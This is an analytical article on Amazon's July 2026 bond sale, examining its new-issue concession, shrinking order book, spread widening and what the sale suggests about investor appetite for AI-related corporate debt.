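Large American companies with good credit ratings usually sell bonds in a single day. IFR reports that Amazon announced its March sale at about 7:30 a.m. New York time and priced the dollar part that same day. The banks begin by naming the maturities on offer and suggesting a spread for each, known as price talk. For Amazon's 40-year note, due in 2066, price talk was about 145 basis points over Treasuries. Banks deliberately start with a high spread to attract early orders, and strong demand then lets them lower it.

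Investors state how much they want to buy, and many also set a limit, the lowest spread they will accept. The banks add up the orders in an order book. Once the orders comfortably exceed the size of the sale, the banks announce a lower spread, called guidance. Traders call this reduction "tightening". Investors who think the new spread is too low can reduce or withdraw their orders without penalty, since nobody has bought anything yet.

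When the banks think they have adjusted the spread enough, they fix the size of the sale and the final spread. They then look up the benchmark Treasury's yield at that moment, add the spread, and set the coupon and price to match. Finally, they allocate the bonds. If orders exceed the bonds available, the banks don't have to cut every order by the same proportion, and they tend to favor investors they expect to keep the bonds.

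Credit Flow Research's *CFR CREDIT CLOSE* (2025) records these steps in detail for Meta's $30 billion sale on 30 October 2025. On Meta's 40-year note, price talk was around 140 basis points, and guidance and the final spread were both 110. Orders for that note peaked at $17.5 billion and finished at $16.5 billion, so the cut of 30 basis points reduced them by only 6%.

The spread on Amazon's 2066 note tightened by about 20 basis points, to roughly 125, according to TTNews. Informa Connect's *And Then There Was One More*, a market report on the week of the sale, puts the tightening across the whole deal at 20 to 25 basis points, compared with an average of 28.3 for investment-grade sales in the first half of 2026. The smaller cut drove away many more orders than Meta's had. GlobalCapital's *The hyperscaler hype could be fading* and SiliconANGLE's *Amazon launches $25B bond sale to fund AI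 infrastructure* (2026) both report that Amazon's order book peaked at about $62 billion and ended at almost $41 billion.

Losing those orders was a good bargain for Amazon. It was selling only $25 billion of bonds, so it couldn't have filled $62 billion of orders, and saving 20 to 25 basis points on $25 billion cuts its interest bill by $50 million to $62 million a year. Borrowers don't want a large final order book for its own sake, and the size of the book depends partly on how hard the banks push.

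A company with plenty of orders can also borrow more than it planned. In March, Amazon initially aimed for $25 billion to $30 billion and sold $37 billion, according to the trade magazine Treasury & Risk. Traders expected Meta's October sale to be about $25 billion before it grew to $30 billion. In July, Amazon aimed for at least $25 billion and sold exactly that amount. A sale as large as March's would have used up nearly all the orders that remained at the final spread.

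Price talk is easy to confuse with the final spread in news reports written before a sale ends. Hoffman wrote early in the afternoon of 7 July that price talk on Amazon's longest bond was higher than in its March sale. That price talk was above the final spread of 130 basis points on Amazon's longest March note, but the July bond, due in 2066, sold at a final spread of about 125.

### How bankers estimate the concession

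Bankers measure the new-issue concession by subtracting the new bond's estimated "fair value" from its final spread. Fair value is the spread at which the bond would trade if it were already in the market, and bankers estimate it from the company's existing bonds.

Meta's ten-year note shows how the concession is usually calculated. Meta already had a bond due in August 2034, which was trading at a spread of 57 basis points. The new note would mature 15 months later, and longer bonds have slightly larger spreads, so Credit Flow Research added 4 basis points to get a fair value of 61. Meta sold the note at a spread of 78, so the concession was 17 basis points. For the 30-year note, an existing bond due in 2054 had a spread of 84 and needed no adjustment. The new note's spread was 98, so the concession was 14.

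The 40-year estimate is less solid. Credit Flow Research took the 30-year fair value of 84 basis points and added 10, because price talk had been 10 basis points higher on the 40-year note than on the 30-year. That gave a fair value of 94 and a concession of 16. But the banks had chosen those opening numbers, and by the end of the day the gap was 12 basis points, which would have made the concession 14. An error of 2 basis points hardly matters when the concession is around 15, but it could account for most or all of the 2 or 3 basis points that an ordinary borrower pays.

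The method doesn't work for a company with no existing bonds to compare. When the laboratory equipment maker Waters sold its first bonds in March 2026, Credit Flow Research (2026) marked the concession as not applicable and listed the bonds of similar companies instead.

Estimates for Amazon's July sale differ for these reasons. Gerut reports that Bank of America put the concession on the longest bonds at 18 to 21 basis points, while Informa Connect gave a range of roughly 13 to 19 for the whole sale. The two ranges can't both be exactly right, because the whole sale includes the longest bonds, but they are as close as such estimates usually get.

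Timing can make a much bigger difference, because Amazon's old bonds, such as the one due in 2046, fell in price during the day. Bank of America and Informa Connect probably used spreads from before most of that fall, which is the right way to measure what Amazon had to offer to sell the new bonds. But a buyer who hoped to earn the 20 basis points by selling the new bond a day later would have missed most of that gain, because the old bonds had become cheaper too.

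### Why a spread can tighten and still leave a large concession

The banks start with a spread well above fair value and then tighten it only part of the way, and the remaining gap is the concession. The table compares Amazon's 40-year note with Meta's and with a ten-year note from the mining company Glencore, in basis points. The Meta and Glencore figures come from Credit Flow Research. Amazon's fair value is based on an assumed concession of 20 basis points, near the middle of Bank of America's range.

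| Note | Fair value | Price talk | Final spread | Tightening | Concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glencore, 10-year | 107 | 140 | 112 | 28 | 5 |
| Meta, 40-year, October 2025 | 94 | 140 | 110 | 30 | 16 |
| Amazon, 40-year, July 2026 | about 105 | about 145 | about 125 | about 20 | about 20 |

Price talk on Amazon's 2066 note was about 40 basis points above fair value, and the banks then cut that gap by half. Informa Connect's figures imply that the average investment-grade sale in the first half of the year started about 31 basis points above fair value and ended 2.5 above it. The 2066 note's large concession therefore came about equally from a more generous opening offer than usual and from less tightening afterward.

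The banks may have offered a generous initial spread because they expected resistance. A senior banker who places new bonds told Informa Connect that investors had been asking for wider spreads for several weeks and were "clearly over the tech stuff", which had hurt their returns.

The banks stopped cutting the spread with $41 billion of orders still in the book. Orders had fallen by about $21 billion as the spread came down by 20 to 25 basis points, or a little under $1 billion per basis point. At that pace, the banks could have cut the spread by another 17 basis points or so before orders fell to $25 billion, the size of the sale, and hardly any concession would have been left.

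But orders probably don't disappear at a steady pace. Discussing Amazon's November 2025 sale, a banker told Hoffman and Laniyan, in *US IG Wrap*, that investors become more sensitive to price as the spread nears fair value and then "jump out". The banks also have to sell every tranche, and demand for one can be weak even when total orders are high. In Meta's October sale, for example, final orders were 5.1 times the amount sold for the seven-year note but only 3.4 times for the 20-year. And some of the $41 billion may have come from investors who ordered more bonds than they wanted.

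### What was normal, and what did the extra yield cost?

The average new-issue concession in the first half of 2026 was 2.51 basis points, according to Informa Connect. In the week of Amazon's sale, the average was 7 basis points. Amazon paid roughly five to eight times the first-half average and two to three times that week's average. Even Deere's Canadian finance arm, which sold $300 million of five-year notes that Friday, paid 9 basis points.

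These averages overstate how unusual Amazon's concession was, because most of the sales in them were far smaller than $25 billion. Comparing Meta with the other companies that sold bonds on the same day in October 2025 better shows the effect of size. HSBC, Santander, NatWest, PPG, MSCI and Hubbell raised between $400 million and $5 billion each, and Credit Flow Research estimates that they paid concessions of 2 to 10 basis points. Meta paid 13 to 17 basis points, with an average of about 15 when weighted by the size of each note. That is close to 16, the middle of Informa Connect's range for Amazon.

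In July, Amazon paid about the same concession as Meta had nine months earlier, when investors were placing a record volume of orders. Most of that concession may be the usual price of selling $25 billion to $30 billion of one technology company's bonds in a day. But two sales are weak evidence of a usual price, and Amazon seems to have paid more on the longest bonds, at 18 to 21 basis points compared with Meta's 14 to 17.

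On the $2.25 billion 2066 note, 20 basis points cost Amazon $4.5 million a year, or $180 million over 40 years. Discounted at the note's own yield, those payments are worth about $65 million today, or 2.9% of the amount borrowed. By comparison, the banks' fees on the dollar part of the March sale were $84.7 million, or 0.23%, according to IFR.

Across all eight tranches, a concession of 16 basis points comes to $40 million a year, while one of 2.5 would have cost about $6 million. The difference is too small to affect whether Amazon builds a data center, since its second-quarter operating income averaged about $40 million every three hours. Investors and analysts care about the concession because it may be a sign of how strong demand was.

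### Which order figures to compare

The cover ratio, the order book divided by the amount sold, is the usual measure of demand for a new bond. Gerut reports Bank of America's ratios of 2.5 for July and 3.2 for March, a drop of a little over a fifth. The drop is larger when both ratios come from the same stage of the sale, because 2.5 is based on the peak order book in July, while 3.2 matches the final one in March.

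| Sale | Amount sold | Peak orders | Peak cover | Final orders | Final cover | Orders lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, October 2025 | $30 billion | $125 billion | 4.2 | $116 billion | 3.9 | 7% |
| Amazon, November 2025 | $15 billion | about $80 billion | 5.3 | about $40 billion | 2.7 | about 50% |
| Amazon, March 2026 | $37 billion | $126 billion | 3.4 | $119 billion | 3.2 | 6% |
| Amazon, July 2026 | $25 billion | $62 billion | 2.5 | $41 billion | 1.6 | 34% |

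Between March and July, Amazon's cover ratio fell by about a quarter based on peak orders and by half based on final orders. Final orders are the better guide to demand at the spread Amazon paid, because peak orders include investors who wanted the bonds only at the opening spread. By that measure, Bank of America's comparison made the July sale look better than it was.

The November sale complicates the story. It lost a larger share of its orders than the July sale did, and nobody treated it as a turning point. Hoffman and Laniyan describe demand as "a bit soft", but the bonds held their value afterwards, trading within a few basis points of their original spreads at the end of the week. One banker shrugged off the lost orders, partly because "people know there's probably going to be another Amazon deal next year". (There were two in dollars within eight months.)

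The final order book was also around $40 billion in both sales, but Amazon was selling $15 billion of bonds in November and $25 billion in July. New bonds in general were selling with minimal concessions that week in November, whereas in July Amazon had to offer a concession of 13 to 19 basis points to keep a similar amount of orders.

Older comparisons also mix up peak and final figures. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Jumbo Bond Sale Draws Record $125 Billion of Orders* (2025) says Meta broke a record of $120 billion set by the pharmacy company CVS in 2018, but Credit Flow Research lists CVS's order book at $112.7 billion. The larger number is probably the peak. Credit Flow Research didn't start recording peaks until September 2023, so it couldn't confirm that Meta's was the highest ever. Sources also disagree on final figures. For the brewer AB InBev's 2016 sale, Credit Flow Research lists $110 billion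 of orders and MUFG lists $105 billion.

TTNews compares Amazon's peak orders, at 2.5 times the amount sold, with a 2026 average of about four times for US high-grade bonds. Informa Connect puts the average for the first half at 4.02. If the average is based on final orders, the comparable figure for Amazon is 1.6, but Amazon was well below average either way.

### How far can a cover ratio be trusted?

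Investors often order more bonds than they want. If a fund wants $50 million of a new bond and expects the banks to give it a quarter of whatever it orders, it will order $200 million. If every fund does the same, a sale with just enough real demand will have a cover ratio of four, and each fund will get the quarter it expected. The ratio therefore reflects that expectation more than how many bonds investors wanted.

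Padding orders also makes the ratio fall quickly when enthusiasm fades. Padding is dangerous if other investors stop doing it, so funds that see this risk ask for closer to what they need. In July, orders totaled $41 billion for $25 billion of bonds, so the average investor got 61% of its final order, compared with 31% in March. A fund that had asked for $200 million hoping to get $50 million would have received about $122 million, and would have had to keep bonds it didn't want or sell them at whatever price it could get.

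If investors want $35 billion of bonds but order three times as much, the book is $105 billion. If they order only one and a half times as much, the book halves to about $52 billion, even though they want just as many bonds. Part of Amazon's fall from 3.2 to 1.6 may have happened this way, because investors who can wait for the next sale have less reason to order more than they want in this one. Comments that GlobalCapital collected from investors fit that explanation. One said that the more bonds the hyperscalers sell, the less urgency investors feel about each sale. Another said buyers were more willing to wait for cheaper bonds later.

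Investors who wait also reduce real demand, at least for the company selling bonds that day, so padding can't explain the whole difference in orders. Meta's October sale allows a rough test because its average concession was about the same as Amazon's. Meta had $116 billion of final orders and Amazon had $41 billion. If real demand was equal, almost two-thirds of Meta's orders must have been padding, even if none of Amazon's were. That is possible, but it is a lot to assume. More likely, investors wanted noticeably fewer Amazon bonds at that price, though not as few as the cover ratios imply.

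### Was the sale too big for a high ratio?

Very large sales tend to have lower cover ratios, because investors have only so much money available on any one day. Orders were 2.1 times the amount sold in Verizon's $49 billion sale in 2013, 2.4 times in AB InBev's $46 billion sale, and 2.8 times in CVS's $40 billion sale. On Credit Flow Research's list of the largest order books, the sales of $20 billion to $30 billion have ratios between 3.4 and 4.5.

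That list exaggerates the pattern. It includes only sales with final orders of at least $88 billion, so a $25 billion sale appears only if its orders were at least 3.5 times its size, and weaker sales of that size are left out. The list is more useful as a guide to the upper limit on orders. The largest final total ever was $119 billion, for Amazon's March sale, so no sale of more than $30 billion has ever had final orders of four times its size. It was unrealistic to expect the March sale to match the market average.

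Amazon's July sale was below that limit. Four times $25 billion is $100 billion, and other companies have attracted that much for sales of about the same size:

- Verizon sold $25 billion of bonds in 2021 with final orders of 4.2 times that amount.
- The food company Mars sold $26 billion in March 2025 with final orders of 4.4 times.
- Oracle sold $25 billion in February 2026, and the $109 billion that MUFG lists as its final book would be 4.4 times.
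- Meta sold another $25 billion in April 2026, and Bloomberg's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026) reports that orders peaked at $96 billion, or 3.8 times.

Meta's April sale is the closest match to Amazon's. It was the same size, came from another hyperscaler, and took place less than ten weeks earlier. Size alone can't explain Amazon's peak ratio of 2.5. Amazon's sale of $37 billion of dollar bonds in March, which left many investors with plenty of its debt, may have mattered, but Meta had sold $30 billion only six months before its April sale.

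A low ratio doesn't mean that a sale nearly failed, either. On the day of Meta's record book, NatWest sold $850 million of three-year notes with final orders of 1.9 times that amount, and PPG sold $700 million with orders of 2.1 times. Their concessions were 7 and 10 basis points, respectively. Amazon strictly needed only enough orders to match the amount it was selling, at a spread it was willing to pay. Extra orders give the banks some choice about who gets the bonds, and buyers who receive fewer than they wanted may support the price once trading starts.

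### The weakest since Meta?

Bank of America ranked the July deal's overall "new-issue performance" as the weakest for any hyperscaler since Meta's October 2025 sale. Between the two deals, Alphabet, Amazon, Oracle and Meta had sold at least six large dollar bonds, including Amazon's in November and March.

Meta's sale had the largest order book on record at the time, so Bank of America can't have been ranking the deals by orders alone when it named that sale as the previous low point. "New-issue performance" might refer to the concession, to how the bonds traded after the sale, or to some combination of these and the order book. Gerut's article doesn't specify which. Meta's concession of about 15 basis points was high for a company with that many orders, so a ranking that included the concession could well put the sale near the bottom.

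A large concession can attract record orders. Meta's initial price talk on the 40-year note was 46 basis points above fair value, and investors will order many bonds at that price, especially if they expect the banks to fill only a fraction of each order. Much of the demand was for the discount. If Meta had opened closer to fair value, it would probably have received fewer orders and less admiring press coverage, even if investors' opinion of the company were the same.

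The word "since" also leaves open which of the two sales was weaker, but on the published figures it was Amazon's. Its final cover ratio was less than half of Meta's, and the estimated concession on its longest bonds was higher, even though it was selling $5 billion less. The concession estimates come from different firms, so a gap of a few basis points between them is weak evidence, but the gap in final orders is much too large to be explained by differences between sources.

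Demand had been slipping before July. Meta's peak cover ratio fell from 4.2 in October to 3.8 in April, and Bloomberg already saw signs of investor fatigue in the April sale, where nearly every tranche had a wider spread than in October. Amazon's ratio of 2.5 was a much bigger drop. But buyers of investment-grade bonds still had money to invest. The day after Amazon's sale, the consulting firm Accenture borrowed $5 billion, and investors ordered $19 billion of its bonds.

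## How much more did Amazon pay than in its earlier sales?

For bonds of the same length, Amazon's spreads were at most 7 basis points wider in July than in March, and they were unchanged on three-year and five-year notes. The July spreads were 10 to 40 basis points wider than those in November 2025. The table gives the spreads in basis points from the term sheets for the three dollar-bond sales, the earliest of which is Amazon's *Final Term Sheet* (2025).

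| Term | 17 November 2025 | 10 March 2026 | 7 July 2026 | November to March | March to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30 | 40 | 40 | +10 | 0 |
| 5 years | 40 | 55 | 55 | +15 | 0 |
| 7 years | 47 | 65 | 70 | +18 | +5 |
| 10 years | 55 | 75 | 80 | +20 | +5 |
| 20 years | none sold | 95 | 100 | | +5 |
| 30 years | 75 | 105 | 110 | +30 | +5 |
| 40 years | 85 | 118 | 125 | +33 | +7 |

Most of the widening came before March. The ten-year spread rose by 20 basis points over the first 16 weeks and by 5 over the next 17.

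Spreads widened the most in basis points on the longest bonds, partly because those spreads were larger to begin with. Proportionally, the increases since November are more even: a third on the three-year note, 38% on the five-year and 45% to 49% on everything longer.

The sales are easy to compare because Amazon had the same letter ratings from all three agencies in November as in July. Only November's "seven-year" note is a poor match, because it matures in March 2033, seven years and four months after the sale. A true seven-year note would probably have had a spread about 1 basis point lower.

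Comparing the longest bond in each sale is misleading because the bonds have different terms. The longest March note had a term of 50 years and a spread of 130 basis points, according to Treasury & Risk's *Amazon issuing nearly 50 billion in bonds* (2026). The longest July note had a lower spread of 125 basis points, but its term was ten years shorter.

The July sale was also about a third smaller than the March one. A smaller sale should need less extra yield to attract buyers, so if nothing else had changed, the July spreads should have been a little narrower.

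### How much of the increase came from Treasuries?

Amazon's interest rate rose much more than its spread did, because Treasury yields also rose. The increase on the ten-year notes was split as follows.

| Sale | Treasury yield | Amazon's spread | Amazon's yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 4.13% | 0.55 points | 4.68% |
| March 2026 | about 4.15% | 0.75 points | about 4.90% |
| July 2026 | 4.54% | 0.80 points | 5.34% |

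From November to March, Amazon's ten-year yield rose by 22 basis points, 20 of them from a wider spread over Treasuries. It rose by another 44 from March to July, but 39 of those came from higher Treasury yields and only 5 from the spread. The yield rose twice as fast after March even though the extra yield investors demanded to lend to Amazon rather than the government had almost stopped rising.

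The increase in Amazon's three-year yield since March came entirely from higher Treasury yields. Between November and July, its three-year and 40-year yields both rose by about 70 basis points, judging by the coupons on the July notes. A wider spread over Treasuries accounted for only 10 basis points of the three-year increase, but 40 of the 40-year increase. The rest came from higher Treasury yields.

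The split is only approximate, because Treasury yields and spreads affect each other. Gerut reports that Bank of America thought the sale itself had helped lift the ten-year Treasury yield by 8 basis points on 7 July. This can happen when banks and investors taking on a large amount of new corporate debt sell Treasuries to hedge against changes in interest rates. Even if Amazon caused that entire move, it would explain only 8 of the 39 basis points since March. There were also other reasons for yields to rise that week. Tensions between the US and Iran had pushed up oil and gas prices, and minutes of the Federal Reserve's June meeting showed some officials arguing for a rate increase.

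Treasury yields rose between March and July, which may also have kept Amazon's July spread down. AAM's *July Fixed Income Recap* (2026) says that higher total yields supported investment-grade spreads that month. An insurer that needs to earn 5%, for example, can accept a smaller spread when Treasuries yield 4.5% than when they yield less.

### What the wider spreads cost

To find the yearly cost of the widening since March, multiply the size of each July note in billions of dollars by the change in its spread. The three-year and five-year notes drop out because their spreads didn't change. For the 7-, 10-, 20-, 30- and 40-year notes, the sum is:

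(3 × 5) + (4.5 × 5) + (2.75 × 5) + (4 × 5) + (2.25 × 7) = 87

Each basis point costs $100,000 a year per $1 billion borrowed, so the difference comes to $8.7 million a year, excluding the floating-rate note, which is only 3% of the sale. That is less than 1% of the $1.31 billion a year that Amazon pays on the fixed-rate notes. The extra cost falls as notes mature and will total about $184 million by 2066, without discounting.

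Higher Treasury yields raised Amazon's borrowing costs far more than the wider spread did. On the ten-year note alone, they added $17.6 million a year, compared with $2.25 million from the spread.

The same calculation gives a much larger figure for the widening since November. Amazon sold no 20-year note then, but in March its 20-year spread was two-thirds of the way from the ten-year spread to the 30-year one. On the same pattern, the November spread would have been about 68 basis points, and the July note was 32 wider. Starting with the three-year note, the sum is:

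(3.5 × 10) + (4.25 × 15) + (3 × 23) + (4.5 × 25) + (2.75 × 32) + (4 × 35) + (2.25 × 40) ≈ 598

Amazon pays about $60 million a year more than it would have at November's spreads, and about $51 million of that comes from the widening before March. The 30-year note accounts for the largest share, at $14 million.

### Other companies' spreads had narrowed

Amazon's position had weakened more since March than the change of 0 to 7 basis points suggests. On the day of the sale, Hoffman pointed out that credit spreads for blue-chip borrowers had tightened over the same period. If other companies could borrow at narrower spreads and Amazon couldn't, investors had become less keen on Amazon's bonds compared with the alternatives.

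Bond indices give a rough idea of the size of the shift. The ICE BofA index of US investment-grade corporate bonds had an average spread of 84 basis points on the day of the November sale, according to YCharts' *US Corporate Master Option-Adjusted Spread*. ("Option-adjusted" means the figure allows for companies' rights to redeem bonds early.) Kitco's *US credit markets defy war risks cash drives rally* (2026) reports that the spread fell to 73 in January and was 78 in May.

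Bonds in the same index with seven to ten years left had an average spread of 98 basis points on 10 March and 89 by around the middle of May, according to YCharts' *US Corporate 7-10 Year Option-Adjusted Spread*. If the whole index narrowed by the same 9 basis points, its average spread was about 87 when Amazon sold its March bonds.

The July figure comes from a similar Bloomberg index used by the bond manager IR+M. IR+M's *Weekly Fixed Income Market Update* (2025) put that index at 83 basis points in the week of the November sale, when the ICE BofA index was about 2 points higher. IR+M's *Weekly Fixed Income Market Update* (2026) for 9 July put it at 74, which would be about 76 on the ICE BofA index if the gap were unchanged.

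| Sale | Market average | Amazon's ten-year note | Amazon minus market |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 84 | 55 | −29 |
| March 2026 | about 87 | 75 | about −12 |
| July 2026 | about 76 | 80 | about +4 |

Relative to the market, Amazon's spreads widened about as much from March to July (16 basis points) as from November to March (17). The March and July averages could each be off by a few basis points, so the difference is too small to show which period was worse. Without the comparison to the market, nearly all of the widening in Amazon's spreads came before March.

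Amazon's 80 basis points include the new-issue concession, while the index measures bonds that are already trading. The last column therefore does not mean that investors thought Amazon was riskier than the average company in the index, where most companies have lower credit ratings. Without a concession of about 16 basis points, the middle of the range Informa Connect gave for the whole sale, the ten-year spread would have been about 64, still well below the market average. The index also includes bonds of every maturity, so the changes in the last column are more informative than the levels.

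Investors were also nervous when Amazon borrowed in March. The day before the sale, oil rose above $100 a barrel for the first time since 2022 because of the Iran war. The cost of insuring a basket of investment-grade companies against default reached its highest level since the previous May, then fell when President Trump suggested the war might end soon, according to Bloomberg's *US Credit Markets Rally After Trump Says War Could End Soon* (2026).

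Companies with ratings like Amazon's were paying more as a result. YCharts' *US Corporate AA Option-Adjusted Spread* shows the average spread for AA bonds rising from 45 basis points in late January to 54 on 10 March and 60 on 13 March. Amazon itself probably caused some of that last increase. IR+M's *Weekly Fixed Income Market Update* (2026) for 12 March reports that companies sold more than $100 billion of investment-grade bonds that week, which had happened only twice before, both times in 2020.

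The war scare explains only part of Amazon's wider March spread. Spreads in the broad market had been falling until January, and the scare only returned them to about their November level. From November to March, Amazon's ten-year spread rose 20 basis points.

Broad market conditions explain even less of Amazon's wider spreads in July. Despite renewed tension with Iran and a selloff in technology shares, the Bloomberg index was at the same level on 9 July as at the start of the month. By August, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields was the smallest since 1998, according to Charles Schwab's *Corporates or Treasuries* (2026).

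### Why was the concession so much larger than the rise since March?

Bank of America estimated that Amazon paid a concession of 18 to 21 basis points on its longest bonds, yet those bonds had spreads only 5 to 7 basis points wider than in March. Both figures can be right if the spreads on Amazon's old bonds, from which the concession is measured, had narrowed since March:

concession = rise in the new bond's spread since March + narrowing of the March bond's spread since its sale

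Amazon sold the 30-year note at a spread of 110 basis points. A concession of 18 to 21 basis points means comparable old bonds were trading at 89 to 92. Amazon had sold its March 30-year note at 105, so the spread on that note must have narrowed by 13 to 16 basis points by early July. The same calculation for the 40-year note puts old bonds at 104 to 107, which is 11 to 14 basis points below the March spread of 118.

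This assumes that Bank of America compared the new notes with the March ones, or with bonds that had similar spreads, and that it used prices from before the day's selling. It also leaves out the four-month difference in maturity, which is worth about half a basis point at most. A smaller concession would mean less narrowing. IR+M says only that Amazon paid a concession of more than 10 basis points, but even 10 would mean the old long bonds had narrowed by 3 to 5 basis points.

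The 20-year notes provide a check that doesn't depend on estimates of fair value. The spread on Amazon's old bond due in 2046, presumably the 20-year note from March, had narrowed from 95 basis points to about 76 just before the July sale. That narrowing of about 19 basis points is slightly larger than the estimates for the 30-year and 40-year notes.

The selling on 7 July then cost its holders all the narrowing of the previous four months and a little more.

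The narrowing probably had two causes. Spreads across the market fell by roughly 11 basis points between March and July, on the estimates above. Amazon also sold the March bonds with a concession, and spreads on new bonds often narrow once buyers have absorbed the supply. G-255's *New Supply Report* (2026) looked at 138 bonds that 52 companies sold in the first four weeks of March. By the end of that period, their spreads were on average 6.3 basis points narrower than at issue. G-255's trading model also rated Amazon's March bonds as "attractively priced" for buyers.

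So the increase since March understates how disappointing the July sale was for Amazon. Judging by its old bonds that morning, the company might have hoped to borrow for 30 years at a spread of about 90 basis points, roughly 15 less than in March, but it paid 5 more than in March.

### Why did the average spread on Amazon's debt double?

The DESK reports the largest widening, with the average spread on Amazon's debt, weighted by bond size, rising from 38.1 to 76.8 basis points in a year. None of the spreads in the three sales rose by as large a proportion, even though the comparison with November covers most of the same year.

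The average rose partly because it covers a different set of bonds. Amazon's debt grew by $90.5 billion over the year to $140.7 billion, so almost two-thirds of it was new. (This total presumably leaves out some debt, since Amazon's overall borrowings are about $160 billion.) Amazon had sold many of the old bonds years earlier, and they were now close to maturity. The July notes had much longer to run, so adding them would have raised the average even if investors' view of Amazon hadn't changed.

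The November sale allows a rough estimate of this effect. Its average spread, weighted by size, was about 55 basis points. The July notes would have had almost the same average if Amazon had sold them at November's spreads. Suppose that all $90.5 billion of new debt had a spread of 55 and the other $50.2 billion stayed at 38.1. The average would then be:

(50.2 × 38.1 + 90.5 × 55) / 140.7 ≈ 49

On that estimate, longer maturities account for about 11 of the 39 basis points, and wider spreads account for the other 28. The effect of the longer maturities could be somewhat smaller, because the estimate uses spreads from November, a few months after The DESK's comparison starts, and Amazon's spreads may already have widened by then.

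Much of that 28 probably came in July. The DESK published its figures after Amazon's results on 30 July. AAM, citing a JPMorgan index, reports that hyperscalers' spreads widened by about 27 basis points that month, compared with about 5 for the rest of the market. If Amazon's bonds had moved as much as the group's, July would explain nearly all of the 28. They probably moved less, since the group includes Oracle, which has a much lower credit rating. Even so, the average must have been well below 76.8 when Amazon announced its July sale, so it would be a mistake to assume that investors knew of the doubling when they placed their orders.

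The average is also a poor guide to what Amazon pays, because the coupons on its existing bonds are fixed. The $15 billion it borrowed in November still costs what it did then, though the same notes would have cost about $37 million a year more at July's spreads. Amazon's interest bill would have risen by about $545 million a year only if its spread had gone up by 38.7 basis points on all $140.7 billion.

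## Why did Fortune call the sale a warning?

The widening since March added less than $9 million a year to Amazon's interest bill, so Gerut's warning in Fortune can't have been about the cost. It was about the lenders. Gerut published the article the day after the sale, and its argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Amazon had to offer 18 to 21 basis points of extra yield on its longest bonds.
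2. Investors still ordered less, relative to the size of the sale, than they had in March.
3. Spreads on the hyperscalers' bonds widened by 6 to 15 basis points that day.
4. So AI companies may be building slightly faster than investors are willing to lend.

The premises hold up well, and the conclusion follows almost directly from them if it means that investors were unwilling to buy at the spreads on Amazon's old bonds. They were willing to buy at wider spreads, since they bought all $25 billion and had orders in for another $16 billion.

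The sale is a warning only if AI companies will keep borrowing more and lenders will keep charging more for it. Gerut supports the first prediction with figures showing that AI-related bond sales in just over six months were already almost double those of 2025. One day of trading is weak evidence for the second. Gerut writes cautiously that weaker demand "could be a warning sign", but the headline says the sale "flashed" one.

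### Two bigger claims

A warning about the AI boom could also mean that the data centers won't earn back what they cost. Many investors feared that in July. *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (Ma, 2026) describes a fall in technology shares after the Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K3, an AI model much cheaper than the top American ones. If customers switch to models like it, American AI companies may earn less and cut their spending.

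The bond sale has little bearing on that fear. Cloud prices and signed contracts are much better evidence. Success at AWS would even make Gerut's conclusion more likely, because AWS pays for capacity long before its customers do, so the faster it grows, the more Amazon has to borrow.

The other claim is that Amazon may default. Gerut doesn't suggest that Amazon would struggle to pay, and points out that its operating cash flow had grown by 30% in a year. By October some commentators were saying that AI companies in general might default. Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026) quotes an article on investors' worries that the companies central to the boom won't generate enough cash to service their debts. The article's example is CoreWeave, which rents out data centers for AI and had a five-year bond yielding 15%. The highest coupon on Amazon's July notes is 6.25%,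 on a loan that can run for 40 years.

Even if Gerut is right, more expensive debt alone would hardly slow the building. Goldman Sachs expects the hyperscalers to sell $400 billion of bonds in 2027. An extra percentage point of spread on those bonds would cost $4 billion a year, about half of 1% of the $750 billion in capital expenditure that Murugaboopathy reports the bank expects from them in 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called much of the companies' borrowing "almost yield-agnostic", according to Ma (2026), in *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd*. He said they expect such high returns from AI that they don't much care what they pay.

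A refusal by investors to lend would matter more than a higher interest rate. Many funds limit how much of any one company's debt they hold, and Goldman expects saturation and the concentration of debt in a few companies to become tighter constraints as bond sales accelerate.

### Investors had already lost money in June

Gerut wrote that AI borrowing hadn't rattled bond investors until Amazon "gave them a shake". Two sales in June suggest investors were already nervous.

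In the middle of that month, the AI chipmaker Nvidia sold bonds for the first time in five years. It sought $20 billion, according to Axios' *AI debt boom ramps up with Nvidia bond sale* (2026), and raised $25 billion after investors ordered about $85 billion. Mealha (2026), in *Nvidia raises over €21.5bn in first bond sale since 2021*, took the orders as a sign of strong appetite for AI. But by 26 June the spreads on Nvidia's 20-year and 30-year bonds were about 8 basis points wider than at issue, Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports. Buyers of those bonds had lost roughly 1% compared with holding Treasuries.

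SpaceX, which had acquired the AI developer xAI, did worse with the $25 billion of bonds it sold on 23 June, soon after listing its shares. Orders peaked at almost $90 billion and ended at $73 billion, according to Treasury & Risk (2026). The ten-year bonds had a spread of 140 basis points, about 40 more than the average for other companies in the BBB tier. Within three days, one large dealer was quoting the 30-year bonds at spreads up to 28 basis points wider than at issue, a loss of about 3.5%. Buyers across the whole sale were together down about $305 million relative to Treasuries, and traders couldn't recall another recent deal whose spreads had widened so sharply.

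Traders suspected that many of the buyers were "fast-money accounts", funds that order new bonds to resell them within days for a small profit. After June, such funds had little reason to order Amazon's bonds. IR+M describes the July investors as largely buy-and-hold accounts, which is consistent with those funds staying away. The drop in orders may therefore partly reflect the absence of speculators who would never have held the bonds for long.

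Investors were also absorbing a large supply of bonds. By 23 June, companies had already sold $175 billion of investment-grade debt that month, more than in any previous June.

SpaceX's bonds struggled largely because of concerns specific to the company. S&P expects it to burn cash through 2030, and Fitch called its dependence on Musk a "key rating constraint". In a Bloomberg story reprinted by Treasury & Risk, Grant Nachman of Shorecliff Asset Management explained why lenders wanted higher yields than shareholders' enthusiasm seemed to justify: "The equity market owns the upside, bondholders don't." Meanwhile, spreads had narrowed on Alphabet's long bonds from February and Amazon's bonds from March, so investors in late June seemed to be avoiding particular companies.

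Amazon has one of the strongest ratings of any large borrower and none of SpaceX's problems, so its July sale was more worrying than the larger losses on SpaceX. TTNews took the sale as a sign that there is a limit to the money available for "even the highest-rated hyperscalers". This is probably the best argument for Gerut's view.

### Resistance and robust demand

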